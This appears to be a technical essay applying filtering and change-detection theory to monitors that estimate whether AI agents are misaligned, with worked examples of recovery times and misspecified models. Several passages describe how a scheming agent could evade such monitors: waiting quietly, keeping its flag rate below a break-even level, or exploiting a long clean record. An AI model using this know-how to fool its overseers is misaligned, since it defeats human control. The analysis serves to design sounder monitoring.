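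Readings of the agent's internal activations might also help, but only if a probe scores waiting agents differently from aligned ones while both are behaving well. A probe trained on open misbehaviour may respond only to that misbehaviour, and so would not help distinguish them. Using a probe also requires measuring how often it fires in each hidden state. This takes agents whose state the developer already knows, such as those in which a red team has planted a goal.

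Even a small difference would be enough in principle. If the probe fires on 6% of a waiting agent's steps and 5% of an aligned agent's, each step of a waiting agent adds, on average, about 0.001 to the log-odds. At that rate, the trusting monitor needs roughly 4,600 steps to reach even odds.

### Evidence that runs out

Suppose instead that a misaligned agent gets better at avoiding the classifier, so that its flag rate on step n is 5% plus 15%/n. The rate starts at 20%, falls to 12.5% on the second step and never reaches 5%. Every step therefore provides some evidence, but the average total over an endless deployment is only about 0.26 nats, enough to move the trusting monitor from 1% to 1.3%.

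QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents a theorem of Kakutani's that covers sequences of independent observations like this one. If each observation is possible under both hypotheses, the infinite record either identifies the true hypothesis with certainty or leaves both possible. In QuantEcon's example with Gaussian noise, both remain possible if the difference in means shrinks like 1/n, but the observations eventually identify the true hypothesis if it shrinks like 1/√n.

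*Uniform Observability of Hidden Markov Models and Filter Stability for Unstable Signals* (van Handel, 2009) gives an example in which such fading prevents filter stability. The hidden state is a number that grows exponentially from an unknown start, and each observation is a noisy reading of its reciprocal. Different starting beliefs always lead to different predictions about the observations, so the model is observable. But the reciprocal shrinks so fast relative to the noise that filters with different priors need not converge. This cannot happen in an observable model with finitely many states and fixed tables, but an agent whose flag rate changes at every step does not fit such a model.

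### Kaijser's four-state example

In the late 1950s David Blackwell conjectured that a filter following an ergodic finite chain through noiseless observations would always settle into a single long-run pattern. Chigansky and Liptser, in *On a Role of Predictor in the Filtering Stability*, credit Kaijser with a 1975 counterexample. *A complete solution to Blackwell's unique ergodicity problem for hidden Markov chains* (2009) established a necessary and sufficient condition for the filter to settle in this way.

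Kaijser's example is abstract, but it can describe an agent that works by turns on its assigned task and on a hidden goal. The agent has four states:

1. editing code for the task
2. testing code for the task
3. editing code for the hidden goal
4. testing code for the hidden goal

At each step, the agent either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with equal probability, and state 4 leads back to state 1. The monitor sees without error whether the agent is editing or testing, but not for which purpose.

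Two monitors are told that the agent starts by editing. Monitor A gives the hidden goal a probability of 0.2, and monitor B gives it 0.8. Monitor A then starts with 0.8 on state 1 and 0.2 on state 3. The prediction splits each probability in half, giving 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for states 1 to 4. If the next observation is editing, the monitor discards states 2 and 4 and rescales the rest to 0.8 and 0.2. If it is testing, the monitor discards states 1 and 3 and rescales the rest to the same two values. These probabilities move around the circle with the agent, but their values never change.

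| Step | Observation | Monitor A: probability of hidden goal | Monitor B: probability of hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | editing | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | editing | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | testing | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | editing | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | testing | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | editing | 20% | 80% |

The monitors stay 60 percentage points apart forever, and Mehta's formula for the distance does not depend on time. In this case, watching the agent preserves the error. If the monitors stopped watching and only made predictions, they would be within two percentage points of each other after ten steps, because the agent's state depends less and less on where it started.

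Chigansky and colleagues explain that these errors persist because the record shows exactly when the agent changes state. Anyone who knows its state at one moment can therefore work out its state at every other moment, so the starting state remains relevant throughout. This also suggests an easy remedy, since an investigator who established the agent's goal at one moment would permanently correct both monitors.

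*Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) describes a simpler case of the same failure. The hidden state is +1 or −1, and the monitor sees only the product of the current and previous values, which shows whether the value has changed. Even if each value is a fresh coin toss, a wrong belief about the first value carries over to every later one. A monitor of AI agents could have this problem if its log records only changes.

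Slightly noisy observations let the monitors come to agree again. If they misread one step in a hundred, and know it, then a sequence of editing, testing and editing again has two possible explanations. The agent may have moved twice, which changes its purpose, or the middle reading may be an error and the agent may still be in its first state. Each such ambiguity shifts some probability from one purpose to the other, so the gap between the monitors typically shrinks by about 1% per step, halving roughly every 70 steps. With one misreading in a thousand, halving takes about 700 steps.

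However, noise makes the monitors' beliefs converge by making both monitors lose track of the agent's hidden state. Both beliefs drift towards 50%, and so does the belief of a monitor that knew the starting state, which would have followed the agent perfectly without noise.

Noise has the same stabilising effect in continuous time. In *Asymptotic stability of the Wonham filter for ergodic and nonergodic signals*, Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser give a version of the counterexample whose filter is unstable only when there is no noise. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* notes an exception for more general models but calls it esoteric. Since real classifiers make mistakes, this exact failure is unlikely in practice, and slow recovery is a more realistic concern.

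A difference in timing also repairs the example, and with a better outcome, because the monitors come to agree on the right answer. Chigansky and colleagues create this difference by raising the probability of staying in state 1 above one half. At 0.6, the agent edits for its task for an average of 2.5 steps at a time, but for the hidden goal for only 2. The monitors can then gradually tell from the lengths of the editing spells which purpose is which.

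### Testing a model for detectability

A model is detectable if whatever its observations cannot reveal fades by itself. Van Handel proves that when a model has finitely many states and continuous random noise in its observations, its filter is stable if and only if the model is detectable. The noise is essential, because Kaijser's model is also detectable but has noiseless observations, and its filter is unstable.

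Detectability remains necessary even without noise. Suppose each possible record has the same probability under two monitors' starting beliefs. Each monitor's estimate, averaged over those records, then equals what it would have predicted without watching the agent. If those predictions do not converge, the estimates cannot converge either. For example, the estimates of the trusting and wary monitors of the waiting agent always average 1% and 20%.

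Mehta gives a test that needs only linear algebra. For a yes-or-no classifier, it amounts to building a list of columns, each with one number per state:

1. Start with a column of ones.
2. Take a column from the list and replace each state's number by the average number at the agent's next step.
3. Multiply each entry of the result by that state's flag probability to get a second new column.
4. Add either column to the list unless it is a weighted sum of columns already there, and repeat until nothing new appears.

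With d states, this takes at most d − 1 rounds. If the list ends with d columns, the model is observable and therefore detectable. Otherwise, detectability depends on the shifts of probability between states that leave the average of every column unchanged. The model is detectable if repeatedly applying the transition table shrinks all such shifts to zero.

If aligned, waiting and openly misaligned agents never switch type, the first two columns, with entries in that order, are (1, 1, 1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.20). The next candidate, (0.0025, 0.0025, 0.04), is a weighted sum of these two. The entries for "aligned" and "waiting" are equal in every column, so observations cannot reveal a shift of probability from one to the other. The transition table also leaves that shift unchanged, so the model is not detectable.

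In a variant of this model, aligned and waiting agents turn into each other with probability 0.001 per step, while openly misaligned agents stay as they are. The list of columns is the same, but the transition table multiplies the hidden shift by 0.998 at each step, so the model is detectable even though it is not observable and its state is not ergodic. Monitors with different priors will come to agree, but as with the broken classifier, they will agree only that "aligned" and "waiting" are equally likely.

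In a third version, a waiting agent becomes openly misaligned with probability 0.001 per step, because an opportunity might arise at any time, while an aligned agent never changes. The averaging step now produces the column (0.05, 0.05015, 0.20), which is not a weighted sum of the others. The model therefore has three such columns for three states, which makes it observable. A lack of flags is now evidence of alignment, and 3,000 steps without a rise in flags lower the wary monitor's probability that the agent is waiting from 20% to about 1%. This drop depends entirely on the assumption that opportunities keep arising. If the agent is waiting for something that its developer never allows during monitoring, the first version applies.

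### Forecasts can agree while beliefs differ

Both monitors in Kaijser's example assign editing a probability of 50% at every step, so their predictions of the agent's next action are identical even though their probabilities for why it acts differ by 60 percentage points. Both monitors of the waiting agent likewise predict flags on 5% of steps.

In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved a theorem about such forecasts, known as the merging of opinions. Two observers watch the same sequence of events, starting from different opinions about how it behaves. If they agree on which events are possible, their forecasts of the entire future converge in total variation. The theorem does not require a hidden Markov model.

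The proof in QuantEcon uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two observers assign to the record so far. Under one observer's probabilities, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its current value. A positive quantity with that property must converge, and absolute continuity ensures that the limit is neither zero nor infinite. Once the ratio has settled, new observations hardly change it, so the two observers must assign those observations almost equal probabilities.

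Chigansky and Liptser apply the same idea to filters. They show that the average gap between two monitors' forecasts of the next observation goes to zero, however the hidden state moves, as long as the mistaken prior does not rule out the true starting state. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the average change in the ratio from one step to the next. Unlike the earlier argument, which relied on a limit on total prediction error, theirs does not require a finite KL divergence between the priors.

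In the coin-toss example, monitors that agree about flags must also agree about the agent, because scoring the flags recovers the probability of misalignment. But no score for flags separates a waiting agent from an aligned one. Van Handel accordingly describes filter stability as a merging of opinions with partial information. A company that compared monitors only by how well they forecast flags would rate the trusting and wary monitors equally, even if one were badly wrong about its agents.

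Forecasts may also take a long time to merge. In a QuantEcon simulation, one observer initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and the other expects 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23.

Both observers spread their priors smoothly over all possible rates, so each gives the exact rate of 65% a probability of zero. Their forecasts of the infinite future therefore never approach those of someone who knows the rate. Their forecasts of the next toss still converge to 65%, because the priors give positive probability to every range of rates around it. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as an agent's flag rate, a monitor can learn even if its prior gives the exact value zero probability, but the prior needs to give some probability to values near the truth.

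## Estimating how long recovery takes

A theorem can guarantee that a monitor will eventually correct a wrong belief but give no useful estimate of how long that takes. In the coin-toss example, the mixing theorem guarantees only that the total variation distance between two monitors' beliefs falls to one half within 692 steps, because it ignores the classifier's evidence. Chigansky's *On Exponential Stability of the Nonlinear Filter for Slowly Switching Markov Chains* proves a much sharper result for states that seldom change.

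### How fast two monitors come to agree

If two monitors have the same correct model but different priors, the gap between their probabilities shrinks exponentially in the long run. Chigansky shows that with two hidden states, the rate approaches a weighted average of two KL divergences as switching becomes rare. Each state contributes the KL divergence of the other state's observations from its own, weighted by the share of time the agent spends in that state.

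In the coin-toss example, these divergences are 0.140 nats for a misaligned agent and 0.094 for an aligned one. The agent spends half its time in each condition, so the rate is about 0.117 nats per step. The gap halves roughly every six steps and shrinks by a factor of 100 in about 39 steps.

The classifier adds the same amount to both monitors' log-odds, so its KL divergences set the rate only through the prediction move. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* that this move keeps the log-odds within log((1 − q)/q) of zero, which is 6.907 here, and multiplies any gap between two log-odds by at most 1 − 2q, or 0.998. The gap shrinks this slowly only near even odds. The move multiplies a small gap by 0.91 at a 1% probability of misalignment, and by 0.5 at the outer limit of the log-odds.

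When two monitors are nearly certain of the same state, a prediction that pulls their log-odds towards zero by u multiplies a small gap between them by about e⁻ᵘ. During a long spell in one state the log-odds stop drifting, so these pulls must cancel the classifier's evidence on average. That evidence is 0.140 nats per step while the agent is misaligned and 0.094 while it is aligned, so the logarithm of the gap falls by about the same amount per step. The classifier therefore brings the monitors together indirectly, by pushing both to log-odds where the prediction pulls hardest.

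With more than two states, Chigansky proves only a lower bound on the rate. The bound takes the KL divergence from each state to the one hardest to distinguish from it, and averages these by the share of time spent in each state. If the agent moves slowly among the three states of the earlier example, with flag rates of 5%, 12.5% and 20%, and spends equal time in each, the bound is about 0.025, roughly a fifth of the two-state rate.

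### Three recovery times

These rates describe how quickly monitors agree over a long record, but they do not give the recovery time, which is the number of steps a monitor with a wrong belief needs to reach even odds on the true state.

Recovery time depends on how far the log-odds must rise and how much each step adds. Suppose a monitor gives misalignment a prior of 1 in 10,000 and correctly assumes that the agent never switches. Its log-odds start at −9.21. If the agent is misaligned, each step adds 0.140 on average, so the monitor needs about 66 steps (9.21/0.140) to reach even odds.

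The division rests on Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) use for the same purpose in *Quickest Change Detection*. The average sum of independent steps equals the average step times the average number of steps, provided the stopping rule doesn't depend on future steps. The log-odds always cross zero on a flag and overshoot it by about half a nat. Allowing for this overshoot raises the average recovery time to about 70 steps.

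Individual monitors vary a good deal around that average. Since the agent never switches, the log-odds depend only on how many flags the monitor has seen, so the spread can be calculated from binomial probabilities. At step 64, for example, a monitor needs 13 flags to reach even odds, and a misaligned agent has drawn 12.8 on average. One in ten monitors recovers within 31 steps and half recover within 62, but one in ten is still below even odds after 117.

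Even a prior of one in a million raises the average only to about 99 steps, not counting the overshoot. Clearing an aligned agent takes longer than detecting a misaligned one because an aligned agent's steps provide less evidence. A monitor that gives alignment a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs about 98 aligned steps to reach even odds.

A long record of good behavior can delay recovery far more than a bad prior. Suppose a monitor starts at even odds and assumes that the agent's state never changes. The agent is aligned for 1,000 steps, and then instructions on a web page make it misaligned. By then, the monitor's log-odds of misalignment have fallen to about −94, a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁴¹. If the log-odds rise by 0.140 per misaligned step, the monitor needs about 670 such steps to return to even odds.

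The monitor was right about the agent throughout those 1,000 steps, but it wrongly counts them as evidence about what the agent is doing now. Every three aligned steps add about two steps to the recovery time, without limit, so after 10,000 aligned steps the monitor would need about 6,700 misaligned ones to recover.

A monitor that allows for a switch rate of 0.001 avoids this. Its log-odds after prediction cannot fall below −6.9, however long the good record, so recovery takes at most about 50 steps on average (6.9 / 0.140). The actual average is about 35, because the prediction keeps raising the log-odds while they are far below zero. With this classifier, a monitor that starts at even odds cannot reach −6.9. An unbroken run of quiet steps lowers its log-odds only to −5.2, a probability of 0.5%. It is practically there after 50 steps, so ten thousand more make almost no difference.

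| Monitor | Log-odds when misaligned steps begin | Average recovery, from distance divided by 0.140 | Nine in ten recover within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1 in 10,000, no switching | −9.2 | 66 steps | 118 steps |
| Assumes no switching, after 1,000 aligned steps | −94 on average | 670 steps | about 860 steps |
| Allows for switching at q = 0.001 | −6.9 at worst | at most 50 steps | at most 95 steps |

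The second row uses a normal approximation, which gives a standard deviation of about 140 steps. Part of that variation arises because some agents happen to receive fewer flags during the aligned period, which leaves the monitor even more confident. The last row's 95 steps is a cautious estimate that starts at the limit and leaves out the help from the prediction.

### When slower change helps

Chigansky shows that a monitor can forget its prior faster when the agent changes less often. The clearest case is in continuous time, where there is an exact formula for the forgetting rate of a monitor that sees a two-state signal through steady random noise. When the two signal levels are one unit apart, the noise has unit strength and the switching rates are equal, forgetting is slowest at about 0.024 switches per unit of time. Below that, slower switching makes the monitor forget faster.

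This happens because the monitor's log-odds still favor the old state after every switch. As they cross back through zero, they pass through a region where the prediction step hardly contracts gaps. With fewer switches, they spend less time in that region. If switches become frequent enough, though, mixing dominates and removes the prior's influence directly.

The same method gives a rate of about 0.11 for the coin-toss example at q = 0.001 and about 0.116 at q = 0.0001, so the effect of two monitors' different priors would fade slightly sooner at the lower q. However, both monitors would take longer to detect that an agent with a good record had turned bad. The log-odds can sink to −9.2 instead of −6.9, which raises the simple estimate of the worst average recovery from about 50 steps to 66.

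### Hidden quantities on a continuous scale

Chigansky's other surprise concerns hidden quantities that can take any value on a scale. In the example, the quantity drifts at random around a long-run average, and the monitor sees it through noise of fixed strength. Two monitors start with different estimates. If ε is the speed at which the quantity changes, the gap between their estimates shrinks at the rate

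√(ε + ε²)

This rate is 0.10 when ε = 0.01 and 0.01 when ε = 0.0001. It approaches zero as the quantity stops changing, whereas in the two-state case it approaches a positive value. Monitors can still come to agree about a fixed quantity, but the gap between them then shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the record, as in van Handel's Gaussian example.

The difference comes from how close a wrong answer can be to the right one. With two separate states, the gap between them is fixed, so each step adds the same average evidence against the wrong one. On a continuous scale, some wrong values are always close to the true one and predict almost the same observations.

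This matters when a monitor estimates a degree of misalignment. Suppose the degree runs from 0 to 1 and the flag rate rises evenly with it from 5% to 20%. If the agent's true degree is 1, each step provides on average 0.140 nats of evidence against degree 0, but only 0.0007 against degree 0.9. Overturning odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong value would take about 66 steps if that value were 0, and about 12,600 if it were 0.9.

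A monitor can thus correct a large error about the degree quickly but keep a small one for a very long time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the degree at which an agent becomes dangerous. If an agent of degree 0.9 is tolerable and one of degree 1 is not, the longer recovery time is the relevant one. Sorting agents into two categories makes recovery look fast partly because it leaves out the intermediate cases.

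Less noisy observations can speed up recovery. In *Exponential stability for nonlinear filtering*, Atar and Zeitouni (1997) study a changing hidden number between 0 and 1, with noisy readings whose average differs for every value of that number. Under smoothness conditions, they prove that the forgetting rate grows without limit as the noise in the readings shrinks. A developer who cannot make an agent's disposition change faster could still try to make the probe less noisy.

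### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied the second recovery problem above, in which a good record precedes a change, since the early days of industrial quality control. They call it quickest change detection. A process behaves normally until some unknown moment and differently afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change while limiting false alarms.

Walter Shewhart's control charts looked only at the current measurement, which is simple but slow to reveal small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, published in 1954, also uses past measurements. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios as a filter does, but resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative:

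W → max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio of the new observation)

Page's rule raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Like the limit of −6.9 in the filter, the reset prevents the agent from building up credit for good behaviour. The rule requires the two flag rates and a threshold, but no prior or switch rate.

Page proposed the rule because it was practical, before it was proved optimal. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its average delay in the worst case, taken over both when the change happens and what the monitor saw before it. He showed that, among rules with the same average time between false alarms, the worst-case delay of Page's rule approaches the smallest possible as false alarms become rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the rule is exactly optimal by this criterion.

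Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure somewhat pessimistic, but it suits a monitor that might face an agent with a deceptively good record. A filter that assumes no switching has an unlimited worst-case delay, because the record before the change can always be longer. For Page's rule, the worst case is an agent that is misaligned from the first step, because W starts at zero and a good record cannot lower it further.

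These theorems assume that the observations are independent before and after the change and that the monitor knows both distributions. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for an AI agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that methods that allow each observation to depend on earlier ones may suit language models better. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) nevertheless applies the cumulative sum to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. Its monitors learn only from healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure.

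### The price of fewer false alarms

A threshold of b guarantees an average of at least eᵇ steps before a false alarm. After a change, W rises by the KL divergence per step, so the delay is about b divided by that divergence. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that no rule can detect the change much faster when false alarms are rare.

In the coin-toss example, the delay is about 49 steps at one false alarm per 1,000 steps and about 99 at one per million. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 16 or 17 steps to the delay. A company whose agents take ten million steps a day might have to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms daily at the first setting and ten at the second, so it would probably accept the longer delay.

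A sceptical prior limits false alarms but slows recovery. If the monitor that starts at 1 in 10,000 and assumes no switching raises an alarm at even odds, an aligned agent has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever setting it off, however long the deployment. The same prior is why the monitor takes 66 steps to recover. Whether the prior was a mistake depends on how many agents are really misaligned.

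A 50% probability of misalignment may also be too low to justify shutting an agent down. Raising it to 99% takes that monitor about 33 more steps on average. A monitor that allows for switching takes longer, because its prediction lowers the log-odds whenever they are positive.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

When monitors are scored by average delay, an alarm ten steps late counts as only slightly worse than one on time. But the late alarm is worth much less if the agent has already deleted the backups. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) therefore count an alarm as a success only if it comes within a fixed number of steps after the change.

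For this purpose they use a statistic that contains only the evidence from the most recent window of that length, so that an older record cannot affect it. They prove that the chance of success approaches certainty if the window stays longer, by some fixed proportion, than

log(average steps before a false alarm) / KL divergence

as both the window and the time between false alarms grow. If the window stays short while the company demands ever fewer false alarms, the chance of success may fall to zero.

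The formula can also be used in reverse, to roughly estimate what a monitor can achieve against an agent that needs a given number of steps to do harm. The figures below do this for the coin-toss classifier. They show the scale at which timely detection starts to become likely, but they do not guarantee it.

| Misaligned steps before harm | Average evidence by then | Average steps between false alarms |
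|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 nats | 2 |
| 20 | 2.8 nats | 16 |
| 50 | 7.0 nats | about 1,100 |
| 100 | 14.0 nats | about 1.2 million |

If an agent needs 100 steps, a monitor can catch it in time while almost never raising a false alarm. This classifier would have to raise too many alarms for anyone to follow up if the agent needed only 20. The three recovery times can be compared with these step counts. The monitor that allows for switching would usually reach even odds before the hundredth misaligned step, while the one that assumes no switching would be hundreds of steps late.

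Even the shorter delays leave people little time to act. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, over 65 intervals, for a small language model debugging code. At that pace, 50 steps take little more than a minute and 670 take about 17 minutes. Larger models that reason at length are slower, so these figures probably underestimate the delays for the agents that matter most. Still, a reviewer who checks flagged activity an hour later would arrive after all the recoveries in the table above, and perhaps after the harm.

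Modgil also shows why a monitor should update its evidence by step rather than by elapsed time. One monitor added up an agent's errors and let the total fade with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs through it at nine speeds, changing only the pause between actions. With no pause, the alarm came on in every run and stayed on for nearly all of the remaining steps. With pauses of a minute or more, the alarm never came on. A cumulative sum, which subtracts a fixed amount per action, gave identical alarms at all nine speeds.

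A carefully designed alarm cannot make up for evidence the monitor has not yet received. A misaligned agent that needs only five steps completes them without a flag about a third of the time, and an aligned agent goes five steps without a flag more than three quarters of the time.

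## Allowing for a wrong model of the agent

The recovery times so far assume that the monitor's model has the correct flag rate for each kind of agent and the correct rate of switching between kinds. Misspecification, a mismatch between the monitor's model and the agent's actual behaviour, can make a misaligned agent's behaviour count as evidence of alignment. For example, the careful misaligned agent from the start of the coin-toss example triggers flags on 8% of steps, while the model assumes 20% for misaligned agents. Each step therefore lowers the log-odds of misalignment by 0.047 on average. If the model also assumes that agents never switch, 100 steps lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 1%.

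As the prior's influence fades, the informed and trusting monitors only come to agree on the wrong answer. The trusting monitor starts at 1% and has less than a 14% chance of ever reaching even odds. For this agent, the odds raised to the power 0.436 stay constant on average, so the chance that the odds ever grow 99-fold, as they must to reach even odds, is at most 1/99^0.436.

The direction of the drift depends only on the flag rate f. The log-odds stay level on average when 1.386f = 0.172(1 − f), which gives a break-even rate of 11.0%. An agent eventually looks misaligned if its flag rate is above 11.0% and aligned if its rate is below that. An aligned agent whose security work triggers flags on 12% of steps would add an average of 0.015 to the log-odds per step, and the monitor's estimated probability that it is misaligned would eventually approach 1.

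The careful agent's record contains the evidence needed to identify it. A monitor that assumed a flag rate of 8% for a misaligned agent would gain an average of 0.008 nats per step, and its belief in misalignment would rise from 1% to even odds after about 570 steps. Allowing for switches helps less. At a switch rate of 0.001, the prediction step pulls the belief towards even odds, and this pull balances the misleading evidence at a belief of about 2%, although single flags move the estimate well away from that point.

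### Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

Statisticians have studied this problem for hypotheses that stay fixed while the evidence accumulates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

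For the careful agent, the divergence is 0.008 nats for the hypothesis of a 5% flag rate and 0.055 for the hypothesis of 20%. The monitor settles on "aligned" because 5% is the better approximation to the agent's actual rate of 8%. The log-odds fall by 0.047 per step, the difference between the two divergences.

Berk also showed that the asymptotic carrier may contain several hypotheses and that the belief may keep shifting among them. For example, if an agent is exactly at the break-even rate, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth and the log-odds wander without drift. After 1,000 steps, about three in four monitors that started at even odds would be more than 99% sure of their answer, split evenly between "aligned" and "misaligned". Given enough time, each would switch answers repeatedly. A monitor's confidence therefore doesn't show that its model fits.

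A hypothesis can also be useful without being exactly right. Suppose the monitor adds a third hypothesis, a careful misaligned agent that triggers flags on 10% of steps. That rate is closer to 8% than the aligned hypothesis's rate is, so the new hypothesis gains about 0.006 nats per step on "aligned" and overtakes it after roughly 800 steps from a prior of 1%. The drawback is that the break-even rate falls to 7.2%, so the monitor would also come to suspect an aligned agent whose work triggers flags on 8% of steps.

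### Counting one clue many times

A monitor can have both flag rates right and still be wrong about how the flags depend on each other. The hidden Markov model assumes that each observation depends only on the current state. Suppose an aligned agent opens an old file with a suspicious comment in it. The classifier flags that step and every later step on which the agent rereads the file. Ten such flags amount to one piece of evidence, which should raise a probability from 1% to 3.9%. A monitor that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million, and gets 99.99%.

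If the agent then leaves the file alone, a monitor that assumes no switching needs about 99 ordinary aligned steps to return to even odds. If the agent rereads the file once every ten steps, its overall flag rate is 14.5%, which is above break-even, so the monitor never recovers. Even rereading it once every 15 steps would be enough to prevent recovery.

Repetition can also make a misaligned agent look safe. If one clean check appears in 50 consecutive log entries, a monitor that counts each entry as new evidence subtracts 8.6 from the log-odds of misalignment, when it should subtract 0.17. Starting from even odds, it would put the probability of misalignment at 0.02%, when the evidence supports 46%.

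Pieces of real evidence often overlap only partly. In a standard statistical model, n equally reliable reports whose errors have pairwise correlation r carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent reports. This number never exceeds 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.2, even 100 reports are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates many reports from a single source of evidence. A rule that assumes the reports are independent becomes steadily more overconfident as their number grows, while a rule that accounts for the common source stays close to calibrated.

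Adding more monitors can create the same problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model family, a set of documents or a tool may provide much less independent information than the number of their messages suggests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) measures the overlap between four kinds of verdict on the same agent runs. One kind came from an alarm trained on the verdicts of an oracle, which judged whether each run had failed. The alarm and the oracle disagreed on 20% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if their verdicts were independent. A rule checker and the oracle both judged 178 runs bad, close to the 171 expected by chance. A flag from the rule checker therefore adds more to the oracle's verdict than a flag from the alarm does, but a simple count of flags would weight the two equally.

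Developers can measure the error caused by double counting evidence when they know the exact posterior. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) generates evidence with known dependence and compares remedies, such as removing duplicates, by how close they bring a language model's estimate to that posterior.

### When repeated errors stay bounded

*Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2022) shows that filter stability limits how much a wrong prior harms decisions based on the filter's estimates. But a wrong prior is a single error, whereas a wrong model introduces a new error at every step, and these errors might accumulate.

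Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, explain why the errors from a slightly wrong model need not add up over time. Running a filter with such a model is like running the exact filter and disturbing its belief a little after every step. If the exact filter forgets each disturbance exponentially, old errors fade as new ones arrive. For example, if every step adds an error of e and removes a fraction k of the existing error, the total never exceeds e/k. Forgetting therefore helps a monitor with a wrong model only by keeping small errors from adding up.

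Their theorem covers a state with finitely many values that a monitor observes in continuous time through steady noise. The monitor's model may have the wrong prior, switching rates and average signal in each state. If every state can change directly into every other, the filter's error goes to zero uniformly over unlimited time as the wrong model approaches the right one. The theorem does not specify how close the model must be, and its constants may grow without limit as switches become rare. It therefore gives no guarantee for a monitor that assumes a flag rate of 20% when the actual rate is 8%.

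*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) gives an explicit error bound for a monitor that has the right model but cannot store its full belief, so it replaces the belief with a simpler one after every step. The paper's "mixing rate" is the Dobrushin coefficient of the transition table, from the earlier stability test. Each transition multiplies the KL divergence between any two beliefs by at most one minus the mixing rate, and observations do not raise the divergence on average. If each simplification adds at most e nats, the expected divergence between the exact and simplified beliefs stays below e divided by the mixing rate.

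In the coin-toss example, the mixing rate is 2q = 0.002, so the monitor's total error can be up to 500 times the error of a single step. Rounding the log-odds to the nearest 0.01 adds at most 0.005 nats per step, for a total of at most 2.5 nats. The actual total would be much smaller, because the bound doesn't account for how quickly the classifier makes the filter forget. For the language model whose "low risk" note resets its belief to 1%, a flagged step can add an error of up to 1.5 nats. The bound is then about 730 nats, which is too large to rule anything out, and that monitor never recovered.

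Boyen and Koller's result also helps a company that monitors many agents at once. If ten agents switch independently, the mixing rate of their joint state is at most about one in a trillion, because all ten would have to change for one extreme belief to reach another. But if the monitor's simplified belief treats the agents as independent, the single-agent rate of 0.002 applies again, even if the exact belief contains correlations between agents. The guarantee weakens sharply when the agents influence each other.

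#### A wrong switch rate

González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, treat a monitor with a wrong transition table and a correct observation table. They let e be the largest total variation distance between the right and wrong predictions after one step from the same belief. C is the factor by which a prediction and an update together shrink an existing error. If updates never increase the error on average and C is below one, the expected total variation distance from the correct filter is eventually at most

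e/(1 − C)

Updates can increase the error on average when there are three states, but not when there are two. With two states, any observation leaves the mistaken belief and the correct one in the same order. Since the observations come from the correct model, they also move the mistaken belief towards the correct one on average. The theorem assumes numerical observations, but with two states the same argument works for flags.

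In the coin-toss example, prediction alone gives C = 0.998. If the monitor assumes half the true switch rate, e is 0.0005 and the bound is 0.25. If the classifier's evidence also removed 5% of the error at each step, the bound would fall to about 0.01.

A monitor that assumes the agent never switches has a transition table that is off by e = 0.001. This gives a bound of 0.5, and the monitor's error reaches it. Misaligned steps raise the log-odds by more than aligned steps lower them, so over many switches the log-odds rise by an average of about 0.023 per step. After some hundreds of thousands of steps, the monitor is useless because it permanently assigns a probability of almost 1 to misalignment, although the agent is aligned half the time.

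### The value of observation

Mixing is a property of the agent that a monitor's developer can seldom change, but the developer can improve the observations with more or better sensors. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) bounds the error through the observations. Its theorem allows the prior and both tables to be wrong and does not require the state to mix.

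They call their measure the value of observation, g. It is the largest number for which the distance between the observations that any two beliefs predict is at least g times the distance between the beliefs themselves. The predictions here use the true observation table. If two beliefs about the coin-toss agent differ by 10 percentage points, their predicted flag rates differ by 1.5 points, so g is 0.15. The value is 1 if every observation identifies the state, and 0 if some pair of different beliefs predicts the same observations. (The formal definition in the paper also covers vectors that are not differences between beliefs, which lowers the figure to 0.086, but the proof needs only the differences.)

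The theorem applies to a modified filter. The monitor uses its own inaccurate tables for both the Bayes' rule update and the prediction step. It then replaces a small fraction w of its belief with the uniform distribution, which gives all N states the same probability. No state's probability can then fall below w/N, so the monitor never becomes too confident to correct itself. With two states, this is nearly the same as raising the assumed switch rate by w/2.

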